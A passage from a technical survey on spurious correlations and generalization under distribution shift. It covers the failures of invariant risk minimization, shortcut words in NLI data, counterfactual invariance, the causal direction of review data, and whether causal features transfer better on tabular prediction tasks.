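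An example with two nuisance features and two environments shows how IRM can fail. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and that colour and brightness each equal the label times some strength, plus noise with a variance of 1. The strengths are 1 for colour and 2 for brightness in one environment, and 2 and 1 in the other. Each feature's strength changes between environments, but their sum has a strength of 3 and the same amount of noise in both. A classifier that uses the sum therefore satisfies IRM's condition. If both relations reverse in a new environment, this classifier will usually predict the wrong label. A third environment in which both strengths were 1 would have exposed the problem, because the sum would then have a strength of 2.

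The coloured digits are an unusually easy case because they have two training environments and only one nuisance feature. Photographs can differ in lighting, background, camera and much else, and few data sets have as many environments as there are such differences. Arjovsky and colleagues had a similar but looser result for linear problems, which requires about 100 environments when there are 100 input variables and the representation keeps 10 dimensions. They noted that two environments were often enough in their experiments.

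For non-linear problems, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a predictor that ignores the nuisance features on inputs like those in training but uses them everywhere else. Its IRM penalty is close to zero, and when there are many nuisance features, it would take an enormous sample to distinguish it from a predictor that always ignores them. In an environment far enough from the training ones, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and it is almost always wrong if the nuisance correlations reverse. This proves that a nearly perfect score on IRM's objective doesn't guarantee success, though it doesn't show that training would usually produce such a predictor.

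### When the penalty increases the use of colour

Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem with IRMv1. They reduce the coloured digits to two binary features, shape and colour, and assume that shape indicates the correct label 90 per cent of the time. Colour does so 80 and 75 per cent of the time in the two training environments, so shape is now the better predictor even in training. At test, colour indicates the correct label 10 per cent of the time. The table shows how strongly each method predicts the label that shape indicates, where 1 is certainty, and the method's loss (half the mean squared error).

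| Method | Prediction if colour agrees | Prediction if colour disagrees | Loss, colour 80% right | Loss, colour 75% right | Loss at test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM as first defined | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with a very large λ | 0.96 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

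IRMv1 uses colour more than ordinary training does and has a higher test loss, because its penalty checks only whether scaling all the predictions up or down would lower the loss in each environment. In the environment where colour is right 80 per cent of the time, the correct predictions are about 0.95 when shape and colour agree and 0.38 when they disagree. IRMv1 predicts 0.96 and 0.29, which is slightly too high in the common case and much too low in the rarer one. In both environments, the errors cancel in the derivative of the loss with respect to the scale, so the penalty is zero even though the predictor is not invariant.

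Adding more environments doesn't solve this. Kamath and colleagues show that IRMv1 gives the same answer no matter how many environments are added in which colour is right more than 72 per cent of the time. By contrast, IRM as first defined needs only two different environments to identify the invariant predictors in this example. The failure was milder with real neural networks, where IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training rather than worse.

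Small samples are a further problem. Kamath and colleagues changed the error rates in three environments by at most half a percentage point, to imitate the effect of sampling, and the strictest version of the penalty then left only the useless predictor that always outputs zero. Something similar seems to have happened in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022), which reports training and test losses of 0.69 for one implementation of IRMv1 on two versions of the coloured digits, the same loss as giving each label a 50 per cent chance for every image. Another way of optimising the same objective gave test losses of 0.69 and 0.47, and the paper's alternative objective reduced them to 0.64 and 0.29.

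### Choosing the settings without seeing the test

IRM's success on the coloured digits also depended on information from the test environment. A programmer has to choose λ and other settings. According to Kamath and colleagues, the original experiment used the settings with the highest minimum accuracy across all three environments, including the test one. The settings for ordinary training were arbitrary.

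*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much this matters. Both researchers had worked on the original IRM paper. They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image collections, holding out each environment in turn and choosing the settings in three ways. The table gives average accuracy in the held-out environments.

| Data used to choose the settings | Coloured digits, ordinary training | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven collections, ordinary training | All seven collections, IRM |
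|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare data from the training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training environment, held out in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Data from the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM has a large advantage on the coloured digits only if the programmer can consult the test environment. Without that access, a network that relies on colour looks best, because colour predicts the labels well in the training environments. Across all seven collections, no method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point, however the researchers chose the settings.

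These results leave open whether methods like IRM can work. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz say that other methods might improve with the larger networks and altered training images that made their version of ordinary training so strong. They also question whether some of the tasks are reasonable, such as recognising cartoons after training only on photographs. But they argue that every method in this field assumes some kind of invariance that nobody can test in advance, and that a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings.

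### Different shifts require different constraints

Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process Is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, offer a causal explanation for why methods that do well on one data set fail on another. In their graph, unobserved features C cause the label Y, and C and an attribute A (such as colour or rotation) together determine the image. A good representation should have the same independences as C. Those independences depend on how A is related to Y.

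| Relation between attribute and label | Path from C to A | When C and A are independent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only through the image | Overall, and among images with the same label | Rotation of a digit |
| The label causes the attribute | C → Y → A | Among images with the same label | Colour of a digit |
| Common cause U | C → Y ← U → A | Overall, but not among images with the same label | Region in satellite photographs |
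| Selection S | C → Y → S ← A, with S held fixed | Among images with the same label | Pastures in photographs of cows |

This follows from the rules for chains and colliders, because the label is the middle of a chain when it causes the attribute and a collider when it shares a cause with the attribute. Training the representation to be independent of colour among images with the same label is therefore right for the coloured digits, but the same method is wrong for an attribute that shares a cause with the label. If the causal features also differ between environments, for instance because one hospital sees more women, the method must compare only examples that share both a label and an environment.

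Kaur and colleagues use this to prove that no single independence constraint is valid for every kind of shift. For any method that uses only one, there is some data set on which its error changes between environments. They apply this to IRM too, but that seems too strong. The constraints in the table relate C to the attribute, whereas IRM requires the label to be independent of the environment given the representation. Kaur and colleagues assume that C predicts the label in the same way in every environment, so C always satisfies IRM's condition. The better objection to IRM is that other representations can also satisfy this condition, as Rosenfeld and colleagues showed.

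Data alone are enough to distinguish the kinds of shift only in special cases, such as when the records include every attribute and all those correlated with the label have the same kind of relation to it. Otherwise someone has to say which kind applies. Kaur and colleagues propose a method, Causally Adaptive Constraint Minimization (CACM), in which the user does this. The method then penalises differences in the model's outputs between images with different values of the attribute, comparing only images with the same label when the graph requires it. They tested it on digits, photographs of toys, and birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The figures for birds are the accuracy in the worst group, such as water birds on land.

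| Data and what shifts | Ordinary training | IRM | Best of 15 earlier methods | CACM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: colour | 30.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 70.4% |
| Digits: rotation | 61.9% | 61.2% | 62.5% | 62.4% |
| Digits: colour and rotation | 25.2% | 39.6% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Toys: lighting | 65.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 85.4% |
| Toys: viewing angle | 78.6% | 75.7% | 80.4% | 80.5% |
| Toys: lighting and viewing angle | 64.0% | 61.7% | 64.2% | 69.6% |
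| Birds: background | 66.0% | 61.2% | 78.5% | 84.5% |
| Birds: background and weather | 37.0% | 37.7% | 64.7% | 70.5% |

Part of CACM's lead comes from extra information. In the tests with colour or lighting, only CACM received the colour or lighting of each training image. With rotation or viewing angle alone, all the methods had the same information, and CACM did no better than the best of the others. But all the methods also had the same information in the test with birds and backgrounds, where CACM led by 6 points. Kaur and colleagues chose the settings for every method using data like the test data, so the results don't show how well any of the methods would do without such data.

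The clearest evidence that the graph matters is that CACM does worse when given the wrong one. On the toys with shifting lighting, accuracy was 85.4 per cent when the method compared toys of the same category within the same environment. It fell to 79.7 per cent when the method ignored the environment, 76.2 per cent when it ignored the category and 72.7 per cent when it ignored both. Even the right constraint can fail, because it can't remove the influence of an unrecorded attribute.

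### Environments, sequences and pairs

Recent work is more explicit about what the environments must provide. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) varied how much simulated environments differ. Both ordinary training and IRM improved as the differences grew, and IRM gained more in worst-group accuracy. Methods of this kind were least reliable when the environments were similar and the samples small. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, says that IRM's success depends on spurious correlations varying across environments while the relevant ones stay the same. The researchers therefore built training environments with spurious correlations of different strengths, which they could do only because they had already decided which correlations were spurious.

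Other methods replace labelled environments with a different source of information. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (2025) uses the order of the training data. It looks for a representation in which a detector of distribution shift would register no change over time. In its version of the coloured digits, the relation between colour and label changes halfway through the sequence, and the trained model gives the red and green versions of a digit almost identical representations. As before, this works because the researchers made colour's relation to the label change.

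*GRIT* (2025) supplies causal knowledge directly. Along with the two usual training environments, it uses 256 pairs of images, each pair showing the same digit, with the same label, in red and in green. Each pair shows that a change of colour alone should not change the prediction, a requirement known as counterfactual invariance. Such pairs are easy to make for digits because anyone can recolour an image without altering the digit's shape.

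## Words in reviews: features whose meaning depends on context

Recolouring a digit does not change its shape, but changing one word in a sentence can change the right answer. A word such as "not" can therefore be both a shortcut and part of the sentence's meaning, and researchers disagree about whether to call it spurious.

### Guessing the label from half of the question

The disagreement began with a task called natural language inference. A program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). Researchers built two large data sets, SNLI and MultiNLI, by giving crowd workers premises and asking them to write one hypothesis of each kind for each premise.

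In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. Without the premise, it should do no better than always picking the most common label, which is right about 35 per cent of the time. It correctly labelled 67 per cent of SNLI and about 53 per cent of MultiNLI.

The workers' habits had revealed the labels. A quick way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" strongly indicate contradiction. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025), every hypothesis containing "nobody is" was labelled a contradiction. For entailment, workers often replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged this, because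 their example turned two dogs in a field into "animals outdoors". Other clues have little to do with logic. "Cat" indicates contradiction, probably because so many premises describe photographs of dogs, and *HypoNLI* (2020) reports that 85.2 per cent of hypotheses containing "video games" were contradictions.

More capable models seem to have used these clues too. Gururangan and colleagues split the test questions into easy ones, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three models that read both sentences scored 93.4 per cent on the easy SNLI questions and 72.7 per cent on the hard ones. Some of the hard questions may be difficult for other reasons, so the gap probably overstates the effect of the clues.

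Deleting every contradiction that contains "no" doesn't solve the problem, because the word then becomes a clue to the other two classes. Examples that break the pattern are scarce. In one MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, described in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), only 1,521 are entailments with a negation word.

In these data, workers were given a label and wrote a hypothesis to fit it, just as the experimenters coloured each digit to fit its label. But a digit can be read without its colour, while the meaning of a hypothesis can depend on the word "not". One premise in SNLI describes a woman selling bamboo sticks, and a worker contradicted it by writing that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks", which would no longer contradict the premise if the "not" were removed.

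### The case against every single word

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take the strictest position in *Competency Problems*, arguing that in any task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. Film reviews that contain "amazing" are mostly positive, but the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone. They call a task a competency problem if, given any one word, all the labels remain equally likely.

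They accept that someone who only wants to sort reviews accurately should use the word "amazing" as a feature. But the same correlation in the same reviews is spurious when the aim is to build a machine that understands how language expresses sentiment.

Gardner and colleagues also show how a small bias in collecting data produces such correlations. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative examples, but whenever the collector draws a negative example containing it, they discard it with probability r and draw again. For every positive example with the word, they keep only 1 − r negative ones, so the share of positives among examples with the word is

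1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

With r = 0.5 the share is 67 per cent, and with r = 0.9 it is 91 per cent. A larger sample collected in the same way has the same bias and only makes it easier to detect.

They tested about 28,000 words in SNLI for such deviations, with a strict correction for testing so many. A word that occurs 100 times must appear with one of the three labels about 57 per cent of the time to count as a clue, but for a word that occurs 10,000 times, about 36 per cent is enough. Ordinary words such as "for", "to" and "near" were clues. To see whether a trained model had learned these clues, the researchers gave it isolated words. On average, the model assigned a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability when given one of the 50 words most associated with that label than when given one of the 50 least associated. They caution that a model may treat a word on its own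 differently from the same word in a sentence.

One remedy is to edit existing examples and relabel them. If 60 per cent of the examples containing some word are positive, and editing the rest of the text reverses the label with probability s, the share of positive examples after editing is 0.6(1 − s) + 0.4s. This is 50 per cent if s is one half, but 40 per cent if every edit reverses the label, which leaves an equally strong correlation in the other direction. Gardner and colleagues found roughly this pattern in real edits. In a set of yes-or-no questions, edits changed the answer a little under half the time for a typical word, and nearly all the single-word clues disappeared. In a set of film reviews, where every edit reversed the sentiment, the clues in the edited reviews were about as strong as before.

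Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that the argument also applies to pairs of words. They imagine four training reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so the data are balanced by word. But a program that memorised the four pairs would misread "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". If single words are spurious because context can change their meaning, then pairs are spurious too. Yet balancing the pairs as well, by adding a negative "very good" and so on, would leave nothing to learn from the reviews.

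They also think complete balance is undesirable, because writers leave much unsaid and readers fill the gaps with default assumptions, such as that people are happy to receive a gift. This seems a good objection to training only on balanced data. It is a weaker objection to balanced tests, which can still check whether a program goes beyond its defaults when the context requires it.

### Pizza and negation

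Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, agrees that context can reverse the meaning of almost any word, but objects to treating all single-word correlations alike. Suppose "pizza" and "amazing" both correlate with positive reviews. It is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but much harder to imagine any who use "amazing" as a complaint. Changing the adjective can also reverse a sentence's sentiment, while changing the dish does not affect it.

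Eisenstein makes this precise with an artificial language in which every review consists of a dish, a verb phrase and an adjective, as in "the pizza was delicious". The verb phrase and the adjective determine the sentiment, and the dish does not affect it. A number α between −1 and 1 sets how strongly dish and sentiment are correlated. The table gives the share of all reviews of each kind when α is 0.6.

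| Dish | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α)/4 = 0.40 | (1 − α)/4 = 0.10 |
| Sushi | (1 − α)/4 = 0.10 | (1 + α)/4 = 0.40 |

80 per cent of pizza reviews are positive (0.40/0.50), but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a review's sentiment, so the correlation between dish and sentiment is spurious in Simon's sense. Among reviewers for whom α is −0.6, only 20 per cent of pizza reviews would be positive, and a program that had learned to predict sentiment from the dish would usually be wrong.

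The other two parts of the sentence behave differently. A positive review can say the food "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and a negative one can say it "was disappointing" or "wasn't delicious". Positive and negative reviews are equally common. What each part predicts on its own depends on how often reviewers use negation.

| Positive reviews with negation | Negative reviews with negation | Share positive, given "wasn't" | Share positive, given "delicious" |
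|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% | 83% |

In the first row, neither the verb phrase nor the adjective predicts the sentiment by itself, so both pass Gardner and colleagues' test. Yet changing either one reverses the sentiment of every review. Any other pattern of negation makes the verb phrase or the adjective, or both, predictive. The third row looks more like ordinary English, and nothing about it suggests that the data were collected in a biased way. A richer grammar would have to meet many more such conditions, so Eisenstein expects almost no natural text to pass.

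The statistical and causal tests can therefore give opposite results. "Pizza" predicts the sentiment without affecting it, while the verb phrase and adjective in the first row affect it without predicting it. Anyone with enough reviews can run the statistical test, but it shows only that "pizza" and "delicious" both predict sentiment. Distinguishing them requires knowing that sentiment depends on what the reviewer says about the dish, which is why Eisenstein concludes that any useful definition of spuriousness requires domain knowledge.

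Even the causal test doesn't explain why many researchers dislike a program that treats "wasn't" as a sign of a bad review but don't mind one that treats "delicious" as a sign of a good one. In this language, changing either word reverses the sentiment. Eisenstein tentatively explains the difference by suggesting that, across many different tasks, each word should directly inform only a few labels.

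### Necessary words and sufficient words

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) offers a way to separate these cases by contrasting "not" with the name "Spielberg" in a film review, an example from *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020). Reviews that mention Spielberg tend to be positive, but replacing the name doesn't change the opinion. With "not", a reader has to know whether the word is in the sentence to judge what opinion it expresses.

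Joshi and colleagues use two quantities from Pearl's work on causation. Let Y(X = x) be the label that a text would have if someone set feature X to x and kept the rest. For a feature x and a label y:

- The probability of necessity is P(Y(X ≠ x) ≠ y | X = x, Y = y). Among texts that have the feature and the label, it is the chance that replacing the feature would change the label.
- The probability of sufficiency is P(Y(X = x) = y | X ≠ x, Y ≠ y). Among texts with neither, it is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

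The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency both concern what would have happened to a particular text, so they belong to the third layer of the causal hierarchy. Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. "Spielberg" is low on both probabilities, so it is irrelevant. They class negation as necessary but insufficient. They admit that, by their definition, almost every feature of language is at least slightly spurious, since some context can usually override it.

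Whether a word counts as spurious depends on the task. In language inference, adding "not" to an entailed hypothesis usually produces a contradiction, but a neutral hypothesis usually stays neutral. If those two classes are equally common, the probability of sufficiency for contradiction is about one half. In Eisenstein's artificial reviews, the probability of sufficiency for a negative label is 1, because adding a negation to any positive review that lacks one turns "was delicious" into "wasn't delicious". By this definition negation would not be spurious, even when half of the reviews containing it are positive. The definition measures the effect of adding a word, but a program has to predict the label from the words already in the review.

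To estimate necessity, the researchers had a language model replace the feature in 20 examples and labelled the results themselves. The estimate was 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap (where most words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise) and 0 for punctuation. With so few examples, the difference between 0.8 and 0.7 means little, but both are clearly far from 0.

### Why removing or balancing a needed feature can fail

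If a feature is irrelevant, a tester can change it and check that the program's answer stays the same. Changing a needed feature should change the answer, so testers usually keep the feature and vary the rest of the sentence, which adds new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested one model on sentence pairs with high word overlap but no entailment. The model was right on 93.6 per cent of such pairs in MultiNLI, but on only 56.2 per cent in HANS, a set of specially written sentences. HANS contains constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as "Probably the artists saw the authors", so a low score there may reflect trouble with "probably" as much as reliance on overlap.

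Their training experiments compared overlap with an irrelevant feature that they had planted in MultiNLI, a double exclamation mark that usually went with the neutral label. They first balanced the labels so that neither feature predicted them. Even so, a model trained only on examples with high overlap did badly on examples with low overlap, especially entailments. Judging sentence pairs that share most of their words tends to require knowledge of vocabulary, while judging pairs that share few may require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold. The same experiment with exclamation marks produced no large difference.

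Next they erased each feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly removing whatever direction best revealed it. After about 300 rounds, most of the information about overlap was gone, and accuracy had dropped sharply on non-entailed pairs with high overlap. Erasing negation did less harm at first, but accuracy eventually fell suddenly. Erasing the exclamation marks made little difference.

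Balancing the training data also left the needed features in the model. On a scale where higher values mean that a feature is easier to recover, overlap went from 3.5 to 3.6 and negation stayed at 2.6, while exclamation marks fell from 47.6 to 10.2. It makes sense that negation remained recoverable, because a model must still represent "not" to interpret "not good" correctly. But two other methods meant to break the correlation barely changed the figure for exclamation marks (42.9 and 48.5), so irrelevant features don't reliably become harder to recover.

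The comparison would have been fairer with a natural irrelevant feature, such as a director's name, instead of the exclamation marks. The marks are artificially added to the end of a sentence, while overlap is a relation between two whole sentences and might be harder to remove for that reason alone. Still, the results show that a method which works on a planted marker may fail on negation or overlap. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that one can't tell from their categories which method to use instead.

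### Counterfactual invariance

For irrelevant features there is a clearer goal. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from the common practice of changing something that shouldn't matter, such as "Mexican food" to "Indian food", and checking whether a program's verdict on a review changes. Let Z be the property that shouldn't matter and X(z) the text that would have existed if Z had been z, with all else the same. Counterfactual invariance to Z means that a predictor f gives the same output for every such version of the text:

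f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′,

a requirement that researchers have since applied to the reward models used to train language models.

Ordinary data contain only one version of each text, so nobody can check this directly. Veitch and colleagues instead derive patterns that any invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. These patterns depend on the causal graph, for the same reason that Kaur and colleagues found no single constraint valid for every kind of shift.

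| How the data arose | The predictor's outputs must be independent of Z |
|---|---|
| The label causes the text | Among texts with the same label |
| The text causes the label, and Z and the label share a cause | Overall |
| The text causes the label, and selection alone links Z to the label | Among texts with the same label |

The last row also assumes that the association is "purely spurious", meaning roughly that without the association, the part of the text that Z doesn't affect would be enough to predict the label.

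Film reviews illustrate the first row if the reviewer's rating causes the text. Let Z be the genre. Suppose half the reviews are of comedies and half are of horror films, and that 70 per cent of the comedy reviews are positive but only 30 per cent of the horror reviews are, because the two genres have different fans. A program that classifies every review correctly will reproduce these percentages, so its outputs will be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating, but not overall. If its designers required independence overall, it would have to call the same share of each genre's reviews positive, and at least 20 per cent of its answers would be wrong.

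The second row applies to a program that predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, since readers vote after seeing the text. Here Z is the sentiment. Suppose book reviews are more positive than others and also attract more votes, and that detailed reviews attract more votes whatever their sentiment. A program that uses only detail is invariant to sentiment, and its outputs are independent of sentiment overall. But among reviews that got votes, the critical ones are less likely to be about books, so they are more likely to have got their votes by being detailed. The votes are a collider, like low birth weight, so the condition that suited the film reviews would penalise a program that correctly ignores sentiment.

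### What happens with the wrong condition

Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT, Google's language model, with a penalty for breaking one condition or the other. In the first experiment, they added one of two meaningless suffixes to common words such as "the" in Amazon clothing reviews, and chose the reviews so that the suffix correlated with the rating. They treated the rating as the cause of the text, because reviewers write to explain their scores. With the penalty applied within each rating, swapping the suffixes changed as few as 1.4 per cent of the model's predictions. With the overall penalty, the lowest figure was 2.8 per cent, and strong versions of that penalty greatly reduced accuracy.

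A second experiment used the sentiment of real reviews as the property the model should ignore. In one task the model predicted helpful votes, which the text causes. In the other it predicted whether the product had a "Clothing" tag, which affects the text. The researchers created a correlation between sentiment and each label by selecting reviews or changing how many votes counted as helpful. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predictions changed. In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction made the model less sensitive to the swap. In the clothing task, the mismatched penalty made it more sensitive.

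Matching the penalty to the causal direction also helped when the correlation changed. On votes, a model with no penalty did worse than chance once the correlation had reversed. Models with the right penalty did much better, though they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data.

Their last test returned to negation in MultiNLI. They treated the label as the cause, since the workers wrote each hypothesis to fit it. The penalty within each label greatly improved accuracy on the worst group of examples, while the overall penalty brought no improvement. The within-label penalty can discourage careless use of negation without forbidding its proper use, so this result need not conflict with Joshi and colleagues, who argue that a model should not be invariant to negation at all. A program that labels every pair correctly gives the same answer for all pairs with the same label,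 so it meets the condition, and it will still change its answer when someone deletes a "not".

The same example shows that a program can meet the condition without being invariant. Veitch and colleagues recognise this, and *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) proves that no set of independences guarantees invariance, or even limits how often a predictor's answer would change.

Invariance is also not always desirable. Suppose the phrase "laughed all the way through" appears only in positive reviews of comedies, which makes it a reliable sign of a positive review. But the same reviewer would not have written it about a horror film, so a predictor that is invariant to genre has to ignore it. Veitch and colleagues let the analyst decide, for each use, whether such a dependence counts as spurious.

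### Whether the review causes the rating

Choosing the right penalty requires knowing the causal direction, which is often disputed for text. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, determine the direction by which part of the data came first. They class review sentiment as anticausal, because an author's opinion leads to the text. When messages are classified by the writer's intention, the direction depends on how the labels were collected. If writers state their intention before they write, it causes the text, but if other people read the messages and label them, the text causes the label. Eisenstein treats the review as the cause of its sentiment, but notes that the reverse is defensible.

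MultiNLI has the same ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues draw the words as causes of the label, the opposite of what Veitch and colleagues assume. Each graph is reasonable for a different kind of label. The label could be the instruction a worker received, which came before the hypothesis and shaped it, or a careful reader's verdict on the finished pair, which depends on the pair's words. The two nearly always agree, as a digit's intended and perceived values do, so we can't tell from the records alone which one a data set contains.

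The causal direction between text and rating may vary from one review to the next. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, describe some reviewers who pick a rating and then justify it, and others who list the good and bad points before choosing one. Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to distinguish the two kinds of review by scoring the sentiment of each sentence. They assumed that a considered rating would be close to the average of all the sentences. Based on a psychological finding about how people remember experiences, they assumed that a quick rating would be closer to the average of the most intense sentence and the last one. By this rule, the text came before the rating in 56 per cent of Yelp reviews, 54 per cent of Amazon reviews and 39 per cent of app reviews.

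These figures are hard to trust, because the rule puts every review in one class or the other and the researchers had no record of what the reviewers did. As indirect support, the researchers report that language models predict ratings better when the prompt describes the right causal story. GPT-4 did so on the reviews classed as rating-first, with 75 per cent accuracy from the matching prompt and 71 per cent from the other. But on the reviews classed as text-first, the matching prompt did worse, with 54 per cent against 59.

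Both stories may also leave out the real cause, the reviewer's experience of the film, which can lead to both the stars and the text without either affecting the other. Suppose cheerful people enjoy films more and also choose more comedies, and that stars are only a rough measure of enjoyment. A program that read each person's enjoyment perfectly from the text would then give comedies higher scores, even among reviews with the same number of stars. Both penalties would count against it, even though it ignored genre as its designers wanted. To find out which graph applies, someone would have to ask reviewers how they arrived at their ratings, and Lyu and colleagues point out that this is no longer possible for the established data sets.

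## Sixteen prediction tasks on tables: whether causal features transfer better

Unlike reviews and photographs, a table of records has named columns, such as age, occupation and blood pressure. Researchers can use existing knowledge from medicine or economics to separate the columns that are causes of an outcome from those that are its effects. Tables are therefore a good place to test the common advice that a predictor that has to work in a new setting should use only the causes of what it predicts.

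### The claim about direct causes

The advice is based on the fact that intervening on variables other than Y does not change P(Y | direct causes of Y). A predictor that uses all of Y's direct causes and nothing else therefore stays valid under any such intervention.

A predictor that uses effects of Y has no such protection. A normal temperature is evidence against an infection, but not in a patient who has just taken a drug that lowers fever. Tople, Sharma and Nori (2020), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, point out that anyone who predicts a disease from its symptoms implicitly assumes that nobody will intervene on the symptoms.

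The claim about direct causes assumes that the features include every direct cause of Y and that the new environment does not change how Y responds to those causes. It also assumes that the training data cover the combinations of features that occur in the new environment.

Even when these assumptions hold, the guarantee concerns only the worst case. Suppose again that X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. X₁ has variance 1, and Y and X₂ each equal their cause plus noise with variance 1. The best prediction of Y from X₁ alone is X₁, and the best from both features is their average. The table gives the mean squared error of each predictor if X₂ changes after training.

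| Change to X₂ | Error using X₁ | Error using X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every value rises by 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Every value rises by 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Someone sets it at random, with its old mean and variance | 1 | 2 |

Changes to X₂ cannot affect the first predictor, while a large enough shift can make the second predictor's error arbitrarily large. But X₂ has to rise by more than about 1.4 before leaving it out gives better predictions. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) reports a similar result in simulations with more variables. Using all features gave the best accuracy after a shift, except when the shift was strong and affected only the effects of Y.

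### All features against causal features

Nastl and Hardt's main study used 16 real classification tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. The records in each task come from several domains, or environments. For example, they trained models to predict whether people had a high income using records from parts of the United States outside New England, then tested the models on records from New England.

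The researchers sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. The "causal" set contains features that almost certainly affect the outcome and are unlikely to be affected by it. The "arguably causal" set adds features that may affect the outcome, even if the outcome may also affect them. For diabetes, the causal features are sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Weight, diet and exercise are only arguably causal, because people often change their habits after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease count as effects of diabetes, so they appear only in the full set.

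The table gives approximate accuracies for three of the tasks, read from the study's charts. Each range runs from the worst to the best of four options: using each of the three sets of features, and predicting the most common answer for everyone.

| Task | What differs between domains | Features: causal, arguably causal, all | Accuracy in training domains | Accuracy in new domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
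| High income | Region | 4, 15, 23 | 68–84% | 60–80% |
| Diabetes | Race | 4, 17, 25 | 87.2–87.8% | 82.5–83.5% |
| Unemployment | Education | 11, 21, 26 | 96.6–97.4% | 95–96% |

In all 16 tasks, models using all features had the highest accuracy, within statistical error, in both the training domains and the new one. Models using the arguably causal features did at least as well as those using the causal features. Using causal features reduced the loss of accuracy between domains in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and only because those models made the same prediction for everyone. In seven tasks, models using causal features lost significantly more accuracy than models using all features.

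The size of the advantage varies a lot. Most people in the diabetes and unemployment data don't have the condition being predicted, so a model that always predicts "no" is hard to beat, and all the options fall within about one percentage point. The differences are much larger on the income task.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) reports average accuracies in new domains for some of the same tasks. XGBoost combines many decision trees. Group DRO concentrates on whichever training group has the highest error, and VREx penalises differences in error between training domains.

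| Method | Causal features | Arguably causal features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimization | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

With most methods, nearly all of the improvement comes from moving from the causal to the arguably causal features. Three of the five methods then do slightly worse with the full set. This changes what Nastl and Hardt's main result means, but doesn't contradict it, because they compared the best models they could find for each set of features. The causal set for income contains only age, sex, race and place of birth. It leaves out education and occupation, which surely affect income, so it doesn't meet the condition that every direct cause is present. The arguably causal set comes closer, although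 it probably includes some effects too. Comparing the arguably causal features with the full set is therefore the fairer test of the advice, and the result is close to a tie, which gives no reason to discard the other columns.

### Whether sorting mistakes could explain the result

Nastl and Hardt expected that they had put some features in the wrong set, so they checked how much this mattered. They removed the causal features one at a time, and separately added single features to the arguably causal set. They also tried 500 random subsets of the features in each of 14 tasks, leaving out two hospital tasks that have 7,491 features each. Apart from a few subsets in one task, none of these feature sets clearly beat the full set in the new domain.

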